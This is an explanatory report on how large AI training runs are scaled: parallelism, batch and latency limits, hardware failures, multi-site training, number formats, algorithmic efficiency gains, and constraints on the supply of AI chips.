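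Copies also waste memory if each one stores the whole optimiser state. Developers can divide it among the copies, a technique called sharding. Each copy collects the averaged gradients for its own share of the parameters, adjusts that share and sends the new values to the other copies. With 100 copies, each stores 0.12 bytes of optimiser state per parameter instead of 12. Sharding the optimiser state adds no traffic, because averaging gradients already involves collecting partial results and sending out the totals. Developers can also shard the parameters, but then the chips have to fetch them over the network for most layers.

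Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Suppose two chips share a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others. Each chip holds the parameters for 500 of the incoming numbers, so it can calculate only a partial total for each outgoing number. The chips must add their partial totals together before the next layer can start. In a model with 100 blocks of two layers each, one forward and backward pass requires 400 of these exchanges, one after another.

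Tensor parallelism therefore needs the fastest links available. At Meta, it has to stay within a single group of closely linked chips, according to *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026). It also stops helping when it splits the work into pieces that are too small. To keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, the tables of numbers it multiplies have to measure at least about 900 by 900. With smaller tables, the chip spends its time waiting for data from its own memory.

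With pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. This needs little communication, only one list of numbers per token at each boundary. The difficulty is that later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into microbatches, which follow one another through the pipeline. In a basic schedule:

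**idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + microbatches)**

With 16 stages and a single microbatch, chips are idle 94% of the time. With 32 microbatches, the idle share falls to 32%. A newer schedule can remove the remaining idle time. The backward pass does two calculations for each layer, and the previous stage needs the result of only one, so chips can put off the other until they would otherwise be idle. This schedule requires more memory and, for 16 stages, at least 31 microbatches.

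Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model (its alternative blocks of parameters) on different chips, and the system sends each token's numbers to the chips that hold its experts. Traffic is light if each token uses one expert, and heavier if the chips must combine the outputs of several. Each expert handles only a fraction of the batch, and if the router favours some experts, their chips become a bottleneck.

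Large runs combine these methods, which multiplies the number of chips they can use. For example, a developer could split each layer over 64 chips, divide the layers into 16 stages and run 200 copies of the model, using 204,800 chips in total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if network traffic were the only concern, a developer with 16 times as many chips should double the number of copies, double the number of stages and split each layer over four times as many chips.

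With a batch of 4 million tokens, each of the 200 copies would process 20,000 tokens per step, split into 32 microbatches of 625. An H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to run near its peak, so the developer could double the number of copies, but going much further would need a bigger batch.

### Why bigger batches stop helping

The gradient from a batch is an estimate, because the batch is only a sample of all the text the model could learn from. More tokens make it more accurate, and up to a point the optimiser can then take a proportionally larger step. Once the estimate is good enough, extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

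**gain per step = largest possible gain / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)**

A batch of the critical size achieves half of the largest possible gain. A batch ten times that size achieves 91% of that gain, so ten times the computation brings only 1.8 times the progress.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and it takes more text to tell which adjustment would reduce them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the 1/6 power of training compute, so ten times the compute allows a batch about 1.5 times larger. DeepSeek's researchers found a power of 0.33, which would allow a batch 2.1 times larger for the same increase in compute, but many of their models had trained on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends.

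Under the same rule, a run with ten times the compute uses 3.2 times as many tokens. If the batch grows only 1.5 times, the run needs about 2.1 times as many steps. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. For the run to finish in the same three months, each step must take less than half as long, even though the model is three times as large.

### The latency wall

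No number of chips can shorten a step indefinitely. Even a tiny multiplication took an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, about 4.5 millionths of a second, and sending a result to another chip takes about as long again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore allow at least 9 microseconds per layer. A model with 100 blocks has 200 layers to go through in each direction:

**400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step**

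Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens each, the model could train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which by the rule of 20 suits a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters:

**6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP**

A larger run could not finish in three months, however many of these chips it used. Such a run would also need almost 30 times the estimated stock of public text, so developers would reach other limits before this one.

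Moving data becomes a problem much earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs and looked for the size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

| Hardware | Standard model (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with their usual network | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips joined by links as fast as those within a group of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
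| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at about a twentieth of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about two years and the latency wall in a little over six.

Since 2024, chip speed has grown somewhat more than the bandwidth of the network connecting groups of chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's largest cluster, in New Albany, Ohio, which uses Nvidia's newer GB200 system. This system joins 72 chips at full speed, compared with eight in the H100 system. Each chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, but exchanges data with chips outside its group only twice as fast, at 100 gigabytes a second.

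The limits are approximate because they depend on the square of several uncertain inputs. Doubling the usable batch size or halving the number of layers would quadruple them. If batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek's result implies, the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ in the table rises to 3 × 10³³, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Money might run out first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

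### When chips fail

The simulation also assumes that chips never fail. In a real run, all the copies wait for one another at every step, so one faulty chip can stop the whole job.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports 419 unexpected component failures over 54 days, or one every three hours. Half were in the GPUs or their memory. Meta (2025) attributes over 66% of the interruptions in training the Llama 3 models to hardware, including network switches.

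Prometheus, the New Albany cluster, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) puts it at 536,000 H100-equivalents. While Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there, Lee and colleagues report, the average time between interruptions was about 47,000 chip-hours, and later fixes raised it to more than 54,000. A single chip would therefore run for over five years between interruptions, but a large job has many chips that can fail:

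**47,000 chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips = 0.47 hours, or about 28 minutes**

| Chips in the job | At 47,000 chip-hours | At 54,000 | At 100,000 (Meta's target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 3.3 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 6 minutes |

The Llama figures work out to about one failure per 51,000 chip-hours, so the failure rate per chip has hardly changed in two years. However, the counts may be based on different definitions of an interruption, and a newer chip does more arithmetic in an hour.

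The target comes from ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of press coverage of Meta's account. It also says that, over a year, Meta cut interruptions per 8,000 chips from about 1,000 a day to about 11 a day. The lower rate would be one interruption every 17,000 chip-hours, so it probably covers a different period or a wider range of faults than the 47,000 figure.

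To avoid starting from the beginning after a failure, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and optimiser state. Quirk and colleagues, who work at Meta, modelled a cluster of about 74,000 chips that saves one every 250 seconds. A failure loses 125 seconds of work on average. Detecting it takes another 60 seconds and restarting takes 6 minutes, so each interruption wastes about 9 minutes. If a job on 100,000 chips lost that much every 28 minutes, it would waste about a third of its time.

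Meta did better than that with Muse Wonder, whose goodput (the share of a run's time that yields lasting progress) was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in RL. To reach 85% with an interruption every 28 minutes, a job could lose only about 4 minutes each time. According to ServerNews, Prometheus limits the loss when a fault hits one copy of the model by letting the other copies continue and repeating only the affected step. RL probably has higher goodput because much of its work is generating separate attempts, which don't have to wait for one another.

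Meta also keeps eight chips in each group of 72 on standby, so that one failure doesn't put the whole group out of action. That leaves 11% of the chips idle, but Meta would need spares anyway. In the model by Quirk and colleagues, a cluster without spares inside each group has to hold back 8.6% of its groups as replacements, compared with 1.4% when each group has its own. The total number of idle chips is still somewhat higher with spares in every group. But the working chips can use the power that the spares don't need, which makes them 3.4% faster, so the cluster gets about 2% more done overall.

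Smaller groups would need fewer spares, but they allow less tensor parallelism. Quirk and colleagues estimate that a model runs about 17% faster on groups of 64 working chips than on groups of 16. However, larger groups also introduce their own faults. According to ServerNews, Prometheus has more than 600,000 of the fast links that join chips within groups, and even a slight loss of signal quality makes them disconnect and reconnect frequently.

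All this increases the number of chips a run needs. If 40% utilisation describes only the time when a run is making progress, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 85% goodput needs about 190,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days instead of 160,000. Adding eight spares for every 64 working chips raises the total to about 210,000.

### Training across several sites

Few buildings have enough power and cooling for a cluster of this size. Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres and dug trenches for fibre between them to assemble 129,000 H100s, according to Converge Digest. By early 2025, Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several data centres, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.5.

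Distance between sites slows tensor parallelism far more than data parallelism. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message between sites 500 kilometres apart takes about 2.5 milliseconds. With tensor parallelism, 400 exchanges in sequence would add a second to every pass through the model. Data parallelism needs only one round of averaging per step, so the delay hardly matters if the connection can carry enough data.

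Meta's network carries 16 to 48 petabits a second between each pair of regions in its largest clusters, according to the company's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Even at the lower rate, sending the gradients of a trillion-parameter model would take about a millisecond.

The gradients of a model with 12 billion parameters come to 24 gigabytes, which would take between 38 and 96 seconds to send over an ordinary connection of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. If the sites exchanged gradients at every step, their chips would be idle most of the time.

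DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine each copy's changes from the common starting point into one update, and all continue from the resulting model. Doing this every 100 steps cuts the traffic about a hundredfold.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and training can become unstable if an exchange fails. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which is aimed partly at volunteers with home internet connections, replaces the exact exchange with an approximate one that keeps the differences between copies small but doesn't eliminate them. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested FlexDeMo, another way of reducing traffic, and found that it ran substantially faster than full gradient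 exchange and reached a similar loss.

Google DeepMind's newer version lets each site work at its own pace, so a failure at one doesn't hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid the near-perfect synchronisation that large runs now require. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that, across eight data centres, it needs 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, training efficiency was 88%, compared with 27% for standard methods.

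That is a loss of 12%, but an efficiency figure based on simulated failures probably measures the share of time the chips do useful work. It wouldn't show whether the model learns as much from each token as it would with an exchange at every step. Adding sites is also much like enlarging the batch, since each site learns from its own text before the results are merged, so the critical batch size probably limits how many sites can usefully take part.

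The real test was far smaller than the simulation. *Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Redefines Distributed AI Training* (Dicki, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Even with 1,000 training tokens per parameter, a model of that size takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

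## How far can better algorithms and number formats cut the compute needed?

The chip counts in the last two sections assume a fixed training method, but developers keep finding methods that reach the same quality with less chip time. Most of these methods reduce the number of FLOP needed. Shorter number formats instead let each chip perform the same number of FLOP faster.

### Shorter numbers

Nvidia's GB200 peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit and 10¹⁶ with 4-bit, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At the same utilisation, a run that switched entirely from 16 bits to 4 would need a quarter of the chips.

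A 4-bit number can take very few values. Nvidia's format allows only zero, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Many numbers in a neural network are a few thousandths or less, and would all round to zero. The chip therefore stores a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Suppose a block contains 0.0012, 0.0030 and −0.0006. Dividing by a factor of 0.0005 gives 2.4, 6 and −1.2, which round to 2, 6 and −1. Multiplying these by the factor gives 0.0010, 0.0030 and −0.0005, so two of the three numbers are off by about 17%.

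One very large number in a block forces a large scaling factor, which makes the rest round to zero. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model it trained mostly in this format, describes mixing the numbers together before some of the calculations so that no single one dominates. The chips also round gradients at random, so that 2.4 becomes 2 with 60% probability and 3 with 40%. The rounded values are correct on average, so errors don't build up in one direction over many steps. Nvidia kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers, and several sensitive parts elsewhere, in longer formats.

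To measure the loss in quality, Nvidia went back to three checkpoints from the 4-bit run, switched everything to 16 bits and trained for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's prediction error was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit runs. For 8-bit training, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives a gap of under 0.25%, measured on smaller models.

These gaps matter more than they appear to, because more compute can't remove most of the loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a run the size of Nemotron's would end with a loss of about 1.92, of which only 0.10 is reducible. Lowering that loss by 0.3% would take nearly 40% more compute. This estimate is rough because the formula was fitted to dense models trained on other data, but it suggests that making up for the higher loss of 4-bit training would offset part of its gain in speed.

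DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have used 4-bit numbers more cautiously. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 4-bit parameters in the model's experts, which the chips multiply by 8-bit numbers. Current chips do this no faster than 8-bit arithmetic, so the benefit is in memory. Moonshot AI introduced 4-bit parameters only after pretraining, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). The best evidence for 4-bit pretraining is therefore Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained with less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

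### Fewer parameters per token

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, made the savings from a mixture of experts widely known. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

A dense model of the same size would have taken 18 times as much compute. That overstates the saving, since the dense model would also have been better. A fairer comparison is with a dense model of equal quality. For that comparison, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that sparse models need about half the compute. Some of the experiments on sparse models described above found much larger savings.

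The main drawback of mixture-of-experts models is that they need more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 requires storing 10.7 terabytes, compared with 0.6 terabytes for a dense model with 37 billion parameters. Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek's researchers traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They suppressed these values and stopped updating the router in step with the rest of the network. Both changes helped, though the researchers say they don't fully understand why.

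Developers have nevertheless further reduced the share of experts used for each token. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, according to a reader's notes, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). K3 uses 16 of 896.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
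| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

### Cheaper attention

While a model generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token for attention to use. Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, compresses each record into a short list of numbers. Epoch AI calculates that this roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic for each new token but greatly reduces the data the chip reads from memory, and those reads are usually what limits the chip's speed. Latent attention therefore helps with inference, and with the part of RL in which a model generates its own attempts, more than with pretraining.

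Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. The first merges the stored records of every 4 tokens into a single entry and attends only to the most relevant entries (1,024 in the Pro version). The second merges the records of every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind attends to 1,024 of 250,000 entries and the second to about 7,800. The first kind must still score all 250,000 entries to choose among them, but scoring takes less compute than attention. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored records.

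The saving in pretraining is much smaller because most training text is short. V4's training began with passages of 4,000 tokens. At that length, ordinary attention adds only about 5% to the arithmetic for a model of this width. At a million tokens, it would require roughly ten times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention when the passages reached 64,000 tokens.

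A change to attention can also make shorter numbers usable. Kimi K3's attention includes a running summary in which older information fades. The previous design divided by a number that could become so small that the result no longer fitted into 16 bits, so the chips had to do that part of the calculation on slower circuits. Moonshot limited how fast information can fade, which keeps the result in range, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the model by Diogenes / Oratis. According to the notes, this limit led to a tenfold improvement in how well the operation uses the hardware.

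### Optimisers, data and distillation

The usual optimiser sets each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon, which DeepSeek-V4 and the Kimi models use, treats a layer's parameters as one table and rebalances the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that models learn more from each token with Muon, but training can become unstable. With an added limit inside the attention layers, K2 trained on its 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. Muon also needs each table in one piece, which conflicts with dividing the optimiser state among chips. DeepSeek's solution uses up to 10% more memory and repeats some calculations.

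The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with a very small model, gives an idea of how much further optimiser research can save. Human contestants have cut the number of training steps by 21%, from 3,290 to 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 AI models that searched for improvements on their own. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 811 experiments over nearly nine days. It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a large model, since Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

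Better data may have saved more compute than better optimisers. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the model designs and data sets of 2019 with recent ones. On a simple reading of the results, most of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2024 came from extracting and filtering text better. One filtering method trains a small model to predict which pages will improve performance. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious. They note a claimed tenfold gain from one filtered data set, but find that most older web data sets are within a factor of three of one another. Filtering also discards text, which makes the shortage of training data worse.

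Distillation trains a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher". The student sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contains more information than the one token that actually followed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models that Nvidia distilled for a trillion tokens each, using the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as the teacher. For Super, which has 12 billion active parameters, training the student took about 7 × 10²² FLOP. Running the teacher, Nemotron 3 Ultra, over the same text took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Together these are under 3% of the compute used to pretrain the teacher. But the teacher has to be trained first, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities and doesn't replace the largest training runs.

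Combining these improvements can save less compute than the product of their separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements on small models, one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9. Savings from new techniques also tend to be modest. *Model Carving* (2026) describes a transformer that adjusts the arrangement of its own layers during training. This reduces compute by a factor of about 1.07 in standard models and up to 1.7 in a design that reuses its layers.

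### What the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 paid for

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the leading open models of its time with less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI attributes this to latent attention, improvements to the mixture of experts, and training the model to predict more than one token ahead. It sees the result as part of a normal trend, in which the cost of developing a comparable model falls by a factor of three each year. However, V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1, and over five months that trend would give a factor of 1.6. Much of the difference is probably due to Meta's choice of a dense design for Llama 3.1.

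The well-known cost comes from DeepSeek's own report, which counts 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

**2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million**

The chip-hours are plausible for a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since they imply utilisation of about a third of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek stated that the cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research spending, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, total research spending would be $25 million to $58 million. The rental price also doesn't reflect the cost of owning a cluster. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used would cost about $100 million, including their buildings, at the New Carlisle data centre's $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

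R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was built on V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a compute cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning stage, a figure that excludes the cost of the base model and the research.

### Magic's fiftyfold saving

In September 2026 Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (the model before its later training stages) with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, in a run that cost around $0.5 million. Magic then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, to train a model that beat every open base model Magic tested. The company estimates that training a model this good with DeepSeek's method would cost over $100 million.

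Magic compares models by how well they predict text that was not in its training data. Loss per token would be an unfair measure, because models divide text into tokens differently, so it uses bits per byte:

**bits per byte = loss per token ÷ 0.693 ÷ average bytes per token**

A model with a loss of 2 nats per token and tokens averaging 4.5 bytes scores 0.64 bits per byte, and lower is better. The test text included private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, and had another company check the scores of the open models.

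The size of the saving depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Compared with V4-Pro, it is 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics solutions. Among the papers, it ranges from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science. Compared with Nemotron 3 Ultra, the saving on mathematics solutions is only 15-fold. Magic wants a model for coding and AI research, and deliberately gives low priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people. Some of the saving may therefore come from learning less about other subjects.

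Bits per byte is also a poor measure of how well a finished model follows instructions or completes long tasks, which depends on RL as well. The FLOP count covers only the final run, not the search for the "tens of changes" behind the result or any compute used to prepare data. DeepSeek's model is also small for the amount of text it trained on, which saves on running costs but not on training. A developer that ignored running costs could have reached the same loss with about a third of the training compute, according to the corrected formula for dense models. The formula does not strictly apply to a mixture of experts, but if it is roughly right, this choice alone could account for about a factor of three of Magic's fifty.

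### How fast does efficiency improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain differ mainly because researchers hold different things fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a scaling law to published models, with extra terms that let each parameter and each token count for more over time. It finds that the compute needed for a given prediction error halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year (95% interval: 1.8 to 6.3).

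Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use abilities instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability, and then fitted:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the gain from more compute with an unchanged method. Measured within three families of Llama models, it averaged 0.168. The term b is the quality of the method, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is uncertain mainly because of k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

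*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, gives a higher estimate. It finds that once some model has an ability, the compute needed to match it falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. This is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can copy methods and distil from earlier models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by Gundlach, gives a lower estimate of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. Moonshot's own comparison falls between these, with K3's overall efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier.

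Gundlach and colleagues question whether efficiency improves at a single rate. They tried to find the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On small models, the changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

They found most of the rest by testing how the gains change with scale. The largest came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, but a higher level took 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the switch to transformers is worth a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended adds 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

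**352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400**

That is about 2.1 times a year, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. The estimate extrapolates a long way from models with under 30 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling curve would change the result substantially. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes the finding seriously, and adds that better data may explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

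If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from using an existing invention at ever larger scale. A modern mixture-of-experts model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs grow, while its advantage over a dense transformer stays at a factor of about two.

This matters for estimates of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors, for cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms:

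**1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25**

They round this down to tenfold growth a year, close to the measured rate that outpaced the 2020 forecast. With an algorithmic factor of 1.6, combined growth would be 6-fold a year, or nearly 8,000-fold over five years. With a factor of 6, it would be 22.5-fold a year, or almost 6 million-fold over five years. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in hardware or spending would reduce those gains too.

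### Does efficiency end the need for large clusters?

When R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell sharply because many investors thought developers would need far fewer chips. That view was reasonable for a fixed level of ability. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model with 688 billion parameters that is competitive with strong open models. Pretraining it took about 70 days on only 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, this used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-V3.

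The usual reply is that developers use the saved compute to train larger models. A better method reduces error at every level of compute, but adding compute still reduces it further. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer that becomes three times as efficient and keeps using the same amount of compute can cut the reducible error by about 18%, and a competitor that uses the same gain only to reduce its compute falls behind. *KITE* (2026), which proposes a way to enlarge models with less compute, describes training larger models as the purpose of such research and uses the compute it saves to train a bigger model.

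The companies best known for efficiency have done the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took three times as much pretraining compute as V3. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), compared with K2's 32 billion. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, that would more than triple the training compute, outweighing the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Moonshot also didn't sell K3 as a cheap alternative, as DeepSeek had done with R1.

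The compute saved by better algorithms can also go to serving users. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. But Epoch AI finds that token use is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold.

Final training runs do not necessarily have to grow. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 runs fairly small, but its total need for chips still rose.

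## What limits the supply of AI chips?

Developers who need more chips depend on factories that take years to build. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, a three-month training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 0.8% of that computing power with 8-bit numbers, or 1.6% with 16-bit numbers, but all AI developers and their customers share the same supply.

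Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Better chips account for part of this growth. Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, with the gains coming when buyers switch to a new generation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending, which rises by about two-thirds a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7). Much of that money must go toward more silicon, memory and packaging, which very few companies supply.

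Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's output of three main components went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025:

| Stage of production | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | No estimate |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | About 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% |
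| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron and others | No estimate |

### Lithography machines

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into pieces called dies. A lithography machine prints the circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

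In October 2026, ASML said that its planned production would fall short of customers' demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), which would add 69% in total. ASML is looking into expanding further, and customers are already keen to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

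A shortage of new chipmaking machines limits how fast chipmakers can expand, but it doesn't reduce current output, because installed machines keep working for years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in July that it plans with equipment makers well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck. In October it described equipment as still in tight supply, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026).

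### Logic wafers

The logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Nvidia and the other designers have no factories for these dies, so TSMC makes them, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Current AI chips use the manufacturing processes called 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre, of which 3-nanometre is newer.

AI accelerators used only about an eighth of these wafers in 2025, because phones, PCs and network equipment use them too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore describes logic as a softer constraint than memory or packaging. An AI chip designer who needed more wafers could outbid a phone company instead of waiting for a new factory.

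The four designers can gain wafers by outbidding other customers only until they use the entire supply. Suppose their use of wafers grows by 70% a year, in line with the growth in spending, and total supply stays the same. Their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, 35% in 2027 and 59% in 2028, and they would need the entire supply in 2029. New factories will delay that date, but AI's share is also higher than the 12% figure, which excludes the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres. The ordinary processors use the same manufacturing processes, and TSMC says that AI agents are increasing demand for them.

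TSMC is spending heavily to expand. In July it raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). About 70–80% of this is for advanced processes. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reports (张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*).

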